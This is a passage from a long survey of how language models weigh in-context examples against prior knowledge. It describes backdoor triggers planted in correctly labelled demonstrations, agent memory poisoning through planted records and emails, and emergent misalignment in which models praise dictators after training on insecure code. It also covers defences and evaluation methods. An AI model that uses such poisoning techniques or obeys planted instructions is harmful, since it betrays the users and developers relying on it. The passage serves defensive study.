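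Rewriting the examples before use undoes some of the damage. After GPT-4 paraphrased the altered film reviews, Llama-2-7B recovered to 80.2% where the attacker had added tokens, but only to 52.1% where they had used synonyms. A paraphrase tends to drop stray text at the end of a review but preserves much of the effect of a changed word. Paraphrasing also lowered performance by 5.5 points when the examples were clean.

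### A hidden trigger with correct labels

*Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that a backdoor doesn't need wrong labels either. In its attack, called ICLAttack, the attacker controls all the examples and users only submit queries. To make a model answer "negative" on demand, the attacker adds a phrase to some negative reviews and keeps their correct labels. The model then tends to answer "negative" whenever a new review contains the phrase, even if the review is positive. In a second version, the trigger is the wording of the template around the examples, so the attacker doesn't have to change the user's review.

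The researchers tested open models with 1.3 to 180 billion parameters on film reviews, offensive posts and news topics. They measured how often the trigger produced the attacker's label for texts that belonged to a different category. This success rate averaged 95.0% across Meta's OPT models. On film reviews with the added phrase, the attack succeeded 93.2% of the time against the 13-billion-parameter OPT model. That model's accuracy on ordinary reviews rose from 92.0% to 93.5%.

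Checking the labels can't reveal this attack, because every label is right. Testing the prompt on hand-labelled queries won't reveal it either unless some of them contain the trigger. A developer could look for phrases that recur in examples with one label, add each phrase to a few reviews with the opposite label, and see whether the answers change. This would catch a crude trigger but could easily miss one that is a style or a template.

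The planted examples would not mislead an ideal Bayesian reader. The ordinary sentiment rule already explains every label, so the labels provide no evidence for a rival rule about the phrase, and the reader should keep to its prior. It is a little suspicious that the phrase keeps appearing in unfavourable reviews, but that hardly justifies labelling a delighted customer's review negative.

Newer models seem to come closer to that ideal. In *ICLShield*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on film reviews, which succeeded 93.3% of the time on Llama-2-7B, 47.6% on Llama-3-8B and 7.2% on GPT-4o. On news topics, it succeeded 11.8% of the time on GPT-4o, but some of those successes were probably ordinary mistakes, since the model mislabelled about 10% of clean news items. However, the attack was designed for older models, so GPT-4o might still be vulnerable to one designed for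 it.

### Diluting the attack with clean examples

Ren and colleagues also proposed a defence, called ICLShield, which adds trustworthy examples to the suspect ones. They assume that a model infers two rules from a poisoned prompt, the real task and the attack, and weighs them against each other. If the prompt has m poisoned examples and n clean ones, then approximately:

odds of the task over the attack = prior odds × aᵐ × bⁿ

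Here a is the likelihood ratio for a poisoned example (less than 1), and b is the ratio for a clean one (at least 1). Under the paper's assumptions, the attack's chance of success is at most 1/(1 + odds), so odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the task would limit it to 10%. Adding clean examples increases n and therefore the odds.

The choice of clean examples matters because a well-made backdoor has no effect on text without the trigger. The backdoor predicts ordinary reviews as well as the real task does, so b is 1 and adding such reviews doesn't help. The most useful example would contain something like the trigger but have a different label. Since the defender doesn't know the trigger, ICLShield picks half its examples for their similarity to the suspect set and the other half from those the model labels correctly with the most confidence. In a test on a small model, this combination worked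 better than random clean examples.

The table shows the results for film reviews.

| Model | Attack success without ICLShield | With ICLShield | Accuracy on clean reviews without ICLShield | With ICLShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 99.8% | 30.4% | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| OPT-66B | 100.0% | 76.4% | 87.6% | 68.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 93.3% | 33.1% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.6% | 17.2% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
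| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 3.9% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

The defence did little for OPT-66B: the trigger still worked three-quarters of the time, and the model's ordinary accuracy fell by 19 points. The defence worked much better on the Llama models.

ICLShield requires a collection of clean, labelled examples for the same task, but a developer who has one could usually discard the suspect examples and use the clean ones alone. Mixing the two makes sense mainly when the suspect examples contain something the clean ones lack, such as a user's private labelling rule. But clean examples with ordinary labels would then count as evidence against that rule as well as against the attack.

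### When one example can force any answer

In some models, a single planted example gives an attacker complete control. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, proved this for a transformer with one simplified attention layer, trained to predict numbers. In outline, its prediction from M examples is

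prediction = (1/M) × sum of (label × similarity to the query)

Suppose four examples each have a similarity of 1, and their labels are 10, 12, 9 and 11. The prediction is the average, 42/4, or 10.5. An attacker who wants a prediction of 100 can replace the 11 with 369, because (10 + 12 + 9 + 369)/4 = 100. If the model used the median, the same change would move the prediction only from 10.5 to 11. The simplified transformer cannot recognise and ignore an outlier.

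The attacker can also keep the label ordinary and choose an extreme input, so checking labels alone would not be enough. Anwar and colleagues found that larger transformers, built like GPT-2 but trained only on the same number problems, were also vulnerable, although the attacks that worked on the simple model did not work on them. Training the larger models on poisoned prompts made them much more robust, even against attacks that altered more examples than the attacks used in training. None of these models handles language, so the proof doesn't show that one bad review can make a chatbot say whatever an attacker wants.

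The result is more relevant to models that learn from tables. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) cite it in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, a study of TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which take rows of labelled data as context and predict the label of a new row. A bank could give such a model past loan applications and ask about the next one. The attacker in the study had full access to the model and altered the new row, within realistic limits, to get a particular decision, but did not poison the labelled rows. On a credit dataset, accuracy on the altered rows was 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL.

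Their defence gradually replaces the example rows in the context with altered ones that keep their correct labels, so the model can learn from them what attacks look like. This raised accuracy under attack on the credit data from 9.9% to 41.2% without changing the model's weights. A specialised model trained to resist attacks reached 81.5%, so the bank would still be safer with that model. The defence also depends on the bank controlling the context, because an attacker who could edit the context could undo the defence.

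### Agents that learn from false successes

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted false records of success in the memory of a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o. The agent read a document containing code and ran the code, which created a store of 110 records. Of these, 100 described sound methods and 10 presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a validation step, as approved practice.

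The agent then retrieved 48 past records for 12 ordinary requests, and 23 of those records were planted. The planted records made up 9% of the store but 48% of what the agent retrieved, because Srivastava and He had written them to resemble common requests. Limiting how much one contributor can add to a store may therefore give little protection. There should also be a limit on how many of one contributor's records can enter each prompt.

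Srivastava and He counted only retrievals, so their figures don't show how often the agent would have taken the shortcuts. Other studies measured the effect on behaviour, though with planted preferences or instructions instead of examples. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), once agents had retrieved planted memories relevant to the task, those memories affected the agents' behaviour in 60% of tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 89% with Gemini 3.1. The attacks' overall success rate, which includes cases where the memory was never stored or retrieved, ranged from 3% to 66% for related tasks and never exceeded 5% for unrelated ones.

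An attacker may only need to send an email. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) hid false information in messages to personal assistants, such as a claim that a colleague's address had changed. On average across five agent designs and four models, the assistants stored the false information about 98% of the time, and it later took effect about 60% of the time.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one malicious instruction to something an agent read during its first task, then let the agent carry on with ordinary work. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems and refined the instruction for each. The agent carried out the instruction in 9% of later tasks with Graphiti and 46% with Letta. In a further test with more varied tasks and a memory that already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the rate fell to zero with Letta and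 to 5.3% or less with the other systems. Tests that start with an empty memory can therefore greatly overstate the risk to an agent with an established one.

Yang and colleagues also found that planted material spread. An agent that acted on it could save a new record of what it did, and later retrieve both. These records may look like established practice even though they all originate from one attacker.

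### Bad conduct beyond the examples

Planted examples may also change how a model behaves on subjects they don't mention. Researchers first saw this effect in fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it further on a set of examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a model that was trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and Afonin and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that it can happen without any training when a prompt contains examples of bad conduct in one narrow area.

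One explanation is that the model treats the examples as evidence about their author. Someone who skilfully writes insecure code may well be malicious, and a malicious person would give bad advice on other subjects too. This explanation would also apply to prompts if in-context learning resembles Bayesian inference, but the direct evidence for it comes from fine-tuning. *Persona Subspace* identified a component of the model's internal activity that several kinds of bad conduct share. Blocking that component during training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

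Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model adopts an evil persona. In their experiments, fine-tuned models behaved worst on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. The average correlation between a question's distance from that data and bad conduct was −0.73. When they instead prompted a model to adopt an evil persona, distance made no difference. If prompts and fine-tuning work so differently, an explanation of one may not hold for the other, and the effect in prompts needs its own experiments.

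Planted examples may cause harm beyond the task they show. If an attacker plants replies that promise unauthorised refunds, a developer should check the model's other advice to customers as well as its refunds. A large number of harmful examples can also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

### Limiting what a planted example can do

The most useful protection is provenance, a record of where each example came from and who could have changed it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that current agents have no robust way to track the provenance of what they store. Srivastava and He suggest that an agent attach a cryptographic signature to each record of a task it has completed and checked, and ignore records without one. An attacker who wrote directly to the store could not forge the signature.

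A signature shows only that the agent made the record. Dash and colleagues describe attacks in which an agent reads planted material, follows it and writes up the result as a reusable procedure. The agent would sign that record itself. Provenance therefore has to stay with the content, so that a procedure based on a stranger's web page is still marked as coming from that page after the agent has summarised it.

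Tools that look for hidden instructions are not a substitute, because a false record of a past success may contain no instruction, only a task, a method and a good outcome. Dash and colleagues tested six kinds of attack on two agents. They found that planted content reached memory about half the time, and that existing defences against hidden instructions gave only partial protection.

A developer can also limit how much any one source can change the answer. Suppose a system retrieves eight texts, one of them poisoned, and answers the question separately from every possible set of three. Of the 56 sets, 35 don't contain the poisoned text, so a majority vote would favour the right answer as long as the clean sets agree on it. With two poisoned texts, only 20 sets are clean, which is no longer a majority. *PRA-RAG* (2026) tests a similar method with the same numbers of texts, but merges the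 model's internal representations of the groups instead of taking a vote. The limit has to apply to each source rather than each text, because one attacker can easily write several texts. According to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), many defences of this kind need extra computation or access to the model's internals.

How much protection is worthwhile depends on what the examples can affect. If a person will read the model's labels before anyone uses them, examples from a shared pool may be acceptable with occasional checks. If the examples can lead an agent to pay refunds or send files, they should come from a source the developer has verified, and a person should approve any action that departs from the usual rules. These requirements should still apply when an example appears many times, since an attacker can repeat it as often as a sincere user can.

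### Legitimate rules that look like attacks

Protecting a model from planted examples makes it harder for honest users to teach it something new. *Critical-CoT* (2026) includes a defensive instruction to search the demonstration for any rule the problem doesn't logically require, then ignore the demonstration and solve the problem from scratch. This is reasonable for a maths problem, where the right answer doesn't depend on the examples. But a problem never logically requires a private convention, so the same instruction would make the model discard the user's reversed labels in the eight reviews, where "negative" means "favourable".

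Even an accurate filter can do more harm than good if attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts with an unusual rule come from attackers, and a filter rejects 90% of the attacks and 20% of the legitimate prompts. It will stop 9 attacks and reject 198 legitimate prompts. That is worthwhile if each attack would empty a bank account, but not if each would mislabel a few reviews.

A defence that learns from experience can get worse over time. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a defence that writes its own rules after seeing a successful attack. An attacker can provoke the defence into writing a rule that keeps blocking the agent's legitimate work. The rule may still stop the original attack, so a test that measured only blocked attacks would count it as a success.

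Developers can reduce this drawback by applying the strictest checks only to examples of unknown origin. If the eight reviews come from a shared pool, the model should use the ordinary labels until the user confirms the reversal. Once the user confirms it directly, the filter should allow the rule, even if it looks odd.

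## Changing how much a model defers to examples

Filters against planted examples can also block legitimate rules, and most ways of changing a model's behaviour carry a similar risk. A method can shift a model towards its examples or towards its prior in every prompt, or it can improve discrimination, meaning the model's ability to tell examples it should follow from those it shouldn't.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 400 prompts, 100 for each combination of right or wrong examples and a right or wrong prior. When the answer is a matter of convention, "right" means what the user wanted. The table shows invented counts of correct answers.

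| | Both right | Only the examples right | Only the prior right | Both wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 220 |
| Shifted towards the examples | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 220 |
| Shifted towards the prior | 100 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 220 |
| Better discrimination | 100 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 260 |

Each shift gains 20 correct answers in one middle column and loses 20 in the other. A shift can still be worthwhile if one kind of conflict is much more common. If the examples are right in 90 of every 100 conflicts, the original model answers 60 of the 100 correctly, and the model shifted towards its examples answers 76 correctly.

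A shift in how much a model defers to examples rarely gains exactly as many correct answers as it loses, especially if the model starts at one extreme, so a higher total doesn't prove that discrimination has improved. Gains in both middle columns are much better evidence, because a shift alone can't produce them.

### Changing the prompt

The easiest method is to tell the model what the examples are for. The user with the eight reviews could write, "In this project, 'negative' marks a favourable review." This removes the ambiguity, but small models often fail to follow such a rule. Naming the source of the examples is less reliable, since small models made poor use of a stated accuracy.

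In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried presenting a passage as somebody's opinion by quoting it after "Bob said" and asking for the answer "in Bob's opinion". They also tried adding an instruction to read the passage, and up to 16 counterfactual demonstrations, in which a passage contained an altered fact and the answer followed the passage.

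They gave text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, questions it could already answer, each with a passage in which they had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. They then measured how often it gave its memorised answer rather than the passage's, leaving out cases where it gave neither.

| Prompt | Memorised answers |
|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2% |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0% |
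| Bob's opinion and an instruction | 9.1% |
| Ordinary demonstrations | 53.3% |
| Counterfactual demonstrations | 7.0% |
| Counterfactual demonstrations, Bob's opinion and an instruction | 3.0% |

Ordinary demonstrations made the model rely more on its memory. In these demonstrations, the passage agreed with the facts, so a model could have produced every answer from either the passage or its memory. A well-chosen set of examples should distinguish between the two sources, as counterfactual demonstrations do by using passages that contradict the facts.

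Every passage in this test was false, and Zhou and colleagues counted only agreement with the passage as success. The result therefore shows a large shift towards the context, but not whether the model could recognise a false passage. The opinion prompt is suitable when someone wants to know what Bob thinks, but a developer who used it on a medical question would get Bob's mistakes as well. The prompt also made models better at declining to answer when the passage didn't contain the answer. This is useful, but a model can do it without judging whether the passage is true.

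### Changing how the model chooses its words

A developer who can see a model's probabilities can change how the program picks each word, a step known as decoding. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice, with and without the context, and amplify the difference:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with context − α × score without context

The scores are logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. With only two possible labels, the difference between their logits is the log odds, so the same formula applies to log odds. Suppose that, for the lamp review, the log odds of "negative" are −4 without the eight examples and −1 with them. The model would ordinarily use the second figure, which gives "negative" a probability of 27%. With α set to 1, the adjusted log odds are 2 × (−1) − (−4), or 2, and the probability is 88%. This is a shift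 because the calculation is the same whether the user meant the reversal or swapped two codes by mistake.

The adjustment can have a strong effect. When passages contained a substituted wrong answer, LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the adjustment. The adjustment also raised its accuracy on unaltered passages from 23.8% to 34.0%, because those passages contained the right answer. FLAN-T5 already used passages well, so it had less room to improve. The 11-billion-parameter version rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on the altered passages but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the unaltered ones. Shi and colleagues suggest the drop occurred because FLAN-T5 had been trained on those questions.

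The method needs a change before it suits demonstrations. *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on seven classification tasks, with 16 examples for each. The model averaged 77.6%, but subtracting the scores from a prompt with no examples lowered the average to 73.0%. A likely reason is that examples teach the format and the permitted labels as well as the rule, so the subtraction distorts all three.

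Instead, Peng and colleagues subtract the scores from a prompt with mismatched examples. They keep every label but replace its input with one that belongs under a different label, so the two prompts share a format and labels and differ mainly in how they pair inputs with labels. Subtracting these scores raised the average to 79.4%. All the original examples had correct labels, so the gain doesn't show that the method can detect bad ones. With the eight reviews, the mismatched prompt would follow the ordinary labeling rule, so subtracting its scores would strengthen the reversal whether or not it was deliberate.

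Amplification can also make correct answers wrong. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked a model when the United States normalised relations with China. Without a passage, the model correctly answered 1 January 1979. When given a passage that mentioned a major announcement in 1978, it answered 1978 under both ordinary decoding and three amplifying methods. Irrelevant or misleading passages also led GPT-5.2 to get some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them.

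Their remedy is a gate that chooses how to pick each token:

1. If the context barely changes the probabilities and the model is confident without it, use the scores without context.
2. Otherwise, if the model is confident with the context, use the scores with context.
3. If neither applies, use an amplifying method.

On three open models, the gate protected more of the already correct answers than the amplifying methods did, and it also made better use of helpful passages. It therefore does discriminate between helpful and unhelpful context, but it does so by detecting whether the context has much effect on the model. A persuasive falsehood has a large effect, so it passes through the second step, and eight consistently flipped labels probably would too.

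Decoding methods also have to run the model twice for each token and need access to its scores. Tao and Agrawal couldn't apply the gate to GPT-5.2 because OpenAI doesn't expose those scores.

### Training on arbitrary labels

Training can change how a model treats every later prompt. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) took 22 classification datasets, removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters. Each prompt had 2 to 10 examples of each class. A model can't solve such a prompt from the meaning of the labels, so training rewards it for learning from the examples which label goes with which input.

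They applied symbol tuning to Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned model whose accuracy had never fallen below chance in the first large flipped-label experiment. On new tasks, symbol tuning increased how often the models followed flipped labels by 26.5 percentage points at 8 billion parameters, 33.7 at 62 billion and 34.0 at 540 billion. The training contained no flipped labels, so practice with meaningless labels had evidently made the models rely less on the usual meanings of labels in general.

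The models had started so far below random guessing that these gains only brought them up to about chance on average, and they still gave the ordinary label about half the time. The smallest model lost 6 to 7 points on prompts with ordinary labels, while the larger ones gained between 1 and 4.

The smallest model seems to have come to rely more on examples at the expense of accuracy on ordinary labels. The larger models became better at learning from examples, with no loss on ordinary labels. But Wei and colleagues always scored the models against the rule in the examples. They didn't test whether a symbol-tuned model is more likely to copy accidental errors, which is what a developer would most need to know before using one on users' own spreadsheets.

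### Training on the task itself

If the same convention will apply for years, a developer can train it into the model. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compares putting examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on single examples, and fine-tuning on prompts that each contain several examples. In the third approach, prompts also include examples when the model is used.

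One of their tests was a puzzle called Navigate, which asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. In the flipped version, the model had to answer "No" if the steps led back and "Yes" if they didn't. Gemma-2 27B did very poorly with examples in the prompt alone. Fine-tuning worked much better, and fine-tuning with examples in the prompt worked best.

With fewer than ten examples, plain fine-tuning appeared to do better on flipped labels, but only because it was close to guessing. The models with examples in the prompt were solving the task but answering with the usual labels, which the flipped test counts as wrong. A model can therefore score low on flipped labels even when it understands the task.

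Bornschein and colleagues then added a warning, both during and after fine-tuning, that all the answers were flipped. This considerably improved the results of both kinds of fine-tuning, so training doesn't make a written instruction redundant.

The combined approach also did well on ordinary tasks. Across 23 difficult tasks with 30 examples available, Gemma-2 27B averaged 64.6% with examples in the prompt, 62.6% with plain fine-tuning and 72.3% with both.

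On the flipped puzzle, fine-tuning shifts the model towards one particular rule. That would suit a clinic whose codes never change, but not a general assistant, because the next user may want the ordinary meaning. Bornschein and colleagues didn't test whether the fine-tuned model could switch back. If a user had swapped the codes in a spreadsheet by mistake, a model fine-tuned on it would also keep making that mistake.

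### Comparing confidence in two answers

A model can compare factual claims in examples or documents with what it already knows. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *To Trust or Not to Trust?* on six collections of questions. They paired each question once with a correct passage and once with an incorrect one, and tried three main approaches.

In the rule-based approach, the model answers once from memory and once from the passage. A program keeps the memorised answer if the model's confidence in it is above a threshold. Otherwise it uses the answer from the passage. In the reasoning approach, the model also produces both answers, then writes out how sure it is of each and chooses between them.

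The third approach trains this reasoning. When the passage is right and the model's own answer is wrong, the researchers ask the model to explain why the passage is right. They then tell it that the passage is wrong and collect its argument for the wrong answer. They do the same in reverse when the model is right and the passage is wrong. Preference training then makes the sound argument in each pair more likely than the unsound one.

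The table shows accuracy averaged over the six collections.

| Model and method | Correct passage | Incorrect passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, passage and question only | 93% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini, confidence rule | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini, reasoning | 87% | 52% |
| Llama-3-8B, passage and question only | 92% | 10% |
| Llama-3-8B, confidence rule | 74% | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 80% | 27% |
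| Llama-3-8B, reasoning after preference training | 82% | 42% |

Without any passage, GPT-4o mini answered 59% of the questions correctly and Llama-3-8B 47%. An incorrect passage can't supply an answer the model doesn't know, so neither model could score much above these figures in the last column.

Compared with the simplest prompt, every method lost some accuracy on correct passages and gained far more on incorrect ones. Both models initially accepted almost any passage, so part of that gain could come from a shift towards the prior. The clearest improvement in discrimination came from preference training on Llama's reasoning, which raised accuracy on both kinds of passage. In one case, a false passage claimed that Richard Daley had been mayor of Philadelphia for 21 years. Before training, Llama's reasoning included the fact that Daley had been mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but it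 accepted Philadelphia because the passage was so detailed. After training, Llama answered "Chicago".

Half of the passages in this test were incorrect, a much higher proportion than most developers will face. On these figures, reasoning improves GPT-4o mini's overall accuracy only if more than about 13% of passages are wrong. For Llama with preference training, the threshold is about 23%.

None of this helps when the user's labels follow a private convention. A model has very high confidence that the lamp's owner is pleased and that pleased reviews are normally labeled "positive", so a rule that keeps confident answers would always reject the user's reversed labels. Huang and colleagues measure confidence about facts, but the eight reviews require a measure of confidence about what the user meant.

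### Rewarding good choices

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers, but no written arguments. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied its effect on small models trained from scratch, so the correct prior was known exactly. In their game, a key normally opens a chest 80% of the time, but in 5% of games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lock has changed is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice.

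If there is time for only one more attempt and p is the probability that the lock has been changed, the hammer works with probability p and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − p). The hammer is the better choice when p is above 0.44, so a player should try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, which was about the probability that the lock had changed. Afterwards, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. Both changes were in the right direction, so the models had become better at telling when to abandon the familiar tool. But their choices no longer matched the probabilities, because training rewarded them for opening the chest, not for being well calibrated. After this kind of training, how often a model chooses an option may be a less informative measure of its confidence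 for a developer who wants to use it, for example, to decide when the model should ask the user.

The method also depends on the model sometimes doing the right thing on its own. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. If no attempt uses the hammer and wins, the model can't learn to use it. None of 90 runs learned to switch when the games used for initial training showed a switch in at most one of every 232 decisions after two failures. Reinforcement learning made the model use the hammer even less often.

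A training run had a 50% chance of learning to switch when about 35 groups of attempts were expected to include a winning switch, and a 90% chance when about 80 were. Those figures apply to this game and training method, but a developer can estimate the equivalent count for another model in advance. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had previously seemed unlearnable.

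*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) presents Knowledgeable-R1, a method for much the same problem in question answering. A model that nearly always follows the passage in its prompt seldom answers from what it already knows, so ordinary reinforcement learning has little chance to reward it for doing so. Knowledgeable-R1 first has the model answer without the passage. It then treats those answers as responses to the prompt with the passage and compares them with answers the model gave when the passage was included. If the answers produced without the passage are right more often, training makes them more likely even when the passage is present. The method also reduces the penalty when they are wrong, so that the model doesn't stop producing them.

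Here are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of questions, split into the same four cases as the invented table. "Right" and "wrong" in the first column refer to the original model's answer when it was given no passage.

| Model's own answer | Passage | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| Wrong | Right | 72.2% | 69.1% |
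| Right | Wrong | 46.5% | 79.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.4% | 22.6% |

The model gained 33 points where only its own answer was right and lost 3 points where only the passage was right. That is a much better tradeoff than in the invented shifts, but Llama-3.1-8B lost about 4 points on one set of questions with correct passages. Giving more weight to passage-based answers during training eliminated this kind of loss and kept most of the gain, so developers can adjust that weight to suit the errors they expect.

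CK-PLUG, a decoding method that checks for conflicts between the passage and the model's memory, scored 8.1% on the same set when the passages were wrong, the same as an ordinary prompt. Knowledgeable-R1 scored 37.3%.

### Training on an ideal reasoner's answers

Another approach is to train a model directly on what Bayes' rule recommends. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines models trained this way to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model chooses one of three flights for a user and then sees which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model has to infer how much each matters to the user.

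One version of Gemma-2 9B learned from the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly, and another learned from the users' true choices. After training, the first agreed with the program 84% of the time and the second 69%. Without either kind of training, the model agreed with the program close to one time in three, the rate expected from guessing.

The true answers taught the model less because nobody could know in the early rounds what the user wanted, so the true choice often looked arbitrary given the evidence so far. The program's recommendation was always the best guess from that evidence, even when it turned out to be wrong, so it was a more consistent example to learn from.

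Even so, the trained model followed Bayes' rule only approximately. Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated its beliefs about the user from its internal activity and found a correlation of 0.59 between its updates and the ideal ones, compared with 0.53 for the model trained on true choices. They then calculated the best recommendation exactly from each model's estimated beliefs before the final round. This raised agreement with the program from 84% to 86% for the first model and from 69% to 78% for the model trained on true choices.

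The first model was therefore making nearly the best use of its beliefs, and most of its remaining errors came from errors in those beliefs. Each round starts with the beliefs formed in earlier rounds, and a model that has misjudged how much a user cares about price will recommend the wrong flight even if it reasons perfectly from that belief. Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of the beliefs are imperfect, which could account for part of the gap.

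This training improves discrimination most generally, because it teaches a model how much to change its beliefs in response to each piece of evidence. But the model had no strong prior to overcome in the flight task, whereas it does have one about what "negative" means. Applying the method to labelled examples would require a program with estimates of how often users reverse labels on purpose and how often they do so by accident. If those estimates were wrong, the model would learn the error along with the reasoning.

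### Choosing a method

A developer should start with real prompts in which the examples and the prior disagree, find out what each user wanted, and count separately how often the model wrongly follows the examples and how often it wrongly follows the prior. The developer should then state the intended rule in words and run the same prompts again. If the errors disappear, the model could apply the rule but hadn't inferred it, and a better prompt may be all it needs. If they remain, the model probably needs training.

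| Error | First remedy | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores conventions that users meant | State the convention in the prompt | Fine-tune with examples if the convention is permanent, or use symbol tuning if conventions vary |
| Follows reversals that users didn't mean | Ask the user to confirm | Train on both deliberate and accidental reversals |
| Repeats false claims | Have the model answer from memory first, then compare | Preference training or reinforcement learning with true and false claims |
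| Loses correct answers to irrelevant material | Remove the material | Use a gate during decoding |

Some errors have more specific remedies. A model that obeys instructions in a tool's output needs training on whose instructions take priority. Adding trusted examples can weaken the influence of planted ones. If a vision-language model copies the label of the last example, a small adapter may help.

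Before starting reinforcement learning, the developer should sample many answers to the prompts the model gets wrong. If the right answer almost never appears, the developer should begin with supervised examples or insert right answers among the model's attempts, as Knowledgeable-R1 does.

If a shift is the only method, its value depends on how common each kind of conflict is. Suppose a stronger instruction to follow the examples fixes 20% of the cases where users meant a reversal and spoils 40% of the cases where they didn't. It helps overall only if deliberate reversals are more than twice as common as accidental ones, or if errors on the accidental ones do much less harm.

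## Testing whether a model defers when it should

A test for comparing two models, or for checking whether a new prompt has helped, needs to measure both how often a model follows examples it should ignore and how often it relies on prior knowledge when it should follow the examples. If all the examples were misleading, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring them.

### Deciding what counts as correct

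Each test item needs a stated situation as well as a prompt. Suppose a prompt shows eight reviews with reversed labels, then asks for the label of a favorable lamp review. "Negative" is correct if the user's project reverses the usual meanings, but wrong if someone swapped two codes in the spreadsheet by mistake. An answer key that lists only one correct label for the prompt will therefore misjudge some models.

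The tester can write three versions of each item, all with the same examples and the same final review. In the first, the user explains that the project reverses the usual labels. In the second, the user says a faulty export scrambled the labels and asks for ordinary sentiment. In the third, the user explains nothing. A model that always follows its examples will get the first version right and the second wrong, and a model that never follows them will do the opposite. If the tester gives credit only when a model gets both of those versions right, both of these models score zero.

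*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) similarly pairs each question with one document that contains the answer and another that lacks it, then sorts the responses into correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". If the model answers correctly when given the second document, that suggests it relied on its memory. Whether that is a fault depends on what the user asked for, which is another reason to state the situation.

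Explaining the situation outright mostly tests whether a model follows instructions, so some versions should give less direct evidence, such as a column heading that reads "faults found" or a colleague's comment that the totals looked odd after the export. The tester should decide the right answers for these versions before running any model, ideally by finding out what real users meant in similar cases.

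### Measuring the prior

Before adding any examples, the tester should ask the model each question about 20 times, in fresh conversations, and record how often it gives each answer. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) kept a question only if all five models tested answered it correctly at least 80% of the time without help. Of 142 suitable questions about health, psychology and economics, 86 passed. This ensures that a false document contradicts something the models know, but also removes every question where a model needs correcting.

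A full test includes questions the model's prior gets right and questions it gets wrong, and gives each one correct examples in some prompts and incorrect examples in others. This produces four groups, in which only the examples, only the prior, both or neither are right. Nobody can expect a model to find the right answer when neither is right, but that group is still useful for checking whether the model admits doubt.

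The way the prompt introduces the prior can change the result. Jeripity Venkata's figures for models that had committed to an answer come from conversations in which that answer appeared as the model's own turn. When the user's message instead stated what the model had said, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time, up from 84.0%, and DeepSeek V3 adopted it 80.2% of the time, up from 53.4%. A tester should choose the arrangement that matches how people will use the model and use it throughout.

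### The situated faithfulness score

Huang and colleagues use the term situated faithfulness for the ability to answer correctly whether the supplied context is right or wrong. Their score is a simple average:

situated faithfulness = (accuracy with correct context + accuracy with incorrect context) / 2

A perfect model would answer every question correctly when the context is correct, but could do no better than its accuracy without context when the context is incorrect. The highest possible score is therefore the average of the two, (100% + accuracy without context) / 2.

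Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly from its prior, and that this rate is the same whether the context is right or wrong. The table compares three policies. The ideal policy follows every correct context and otherwise answers from the prior.

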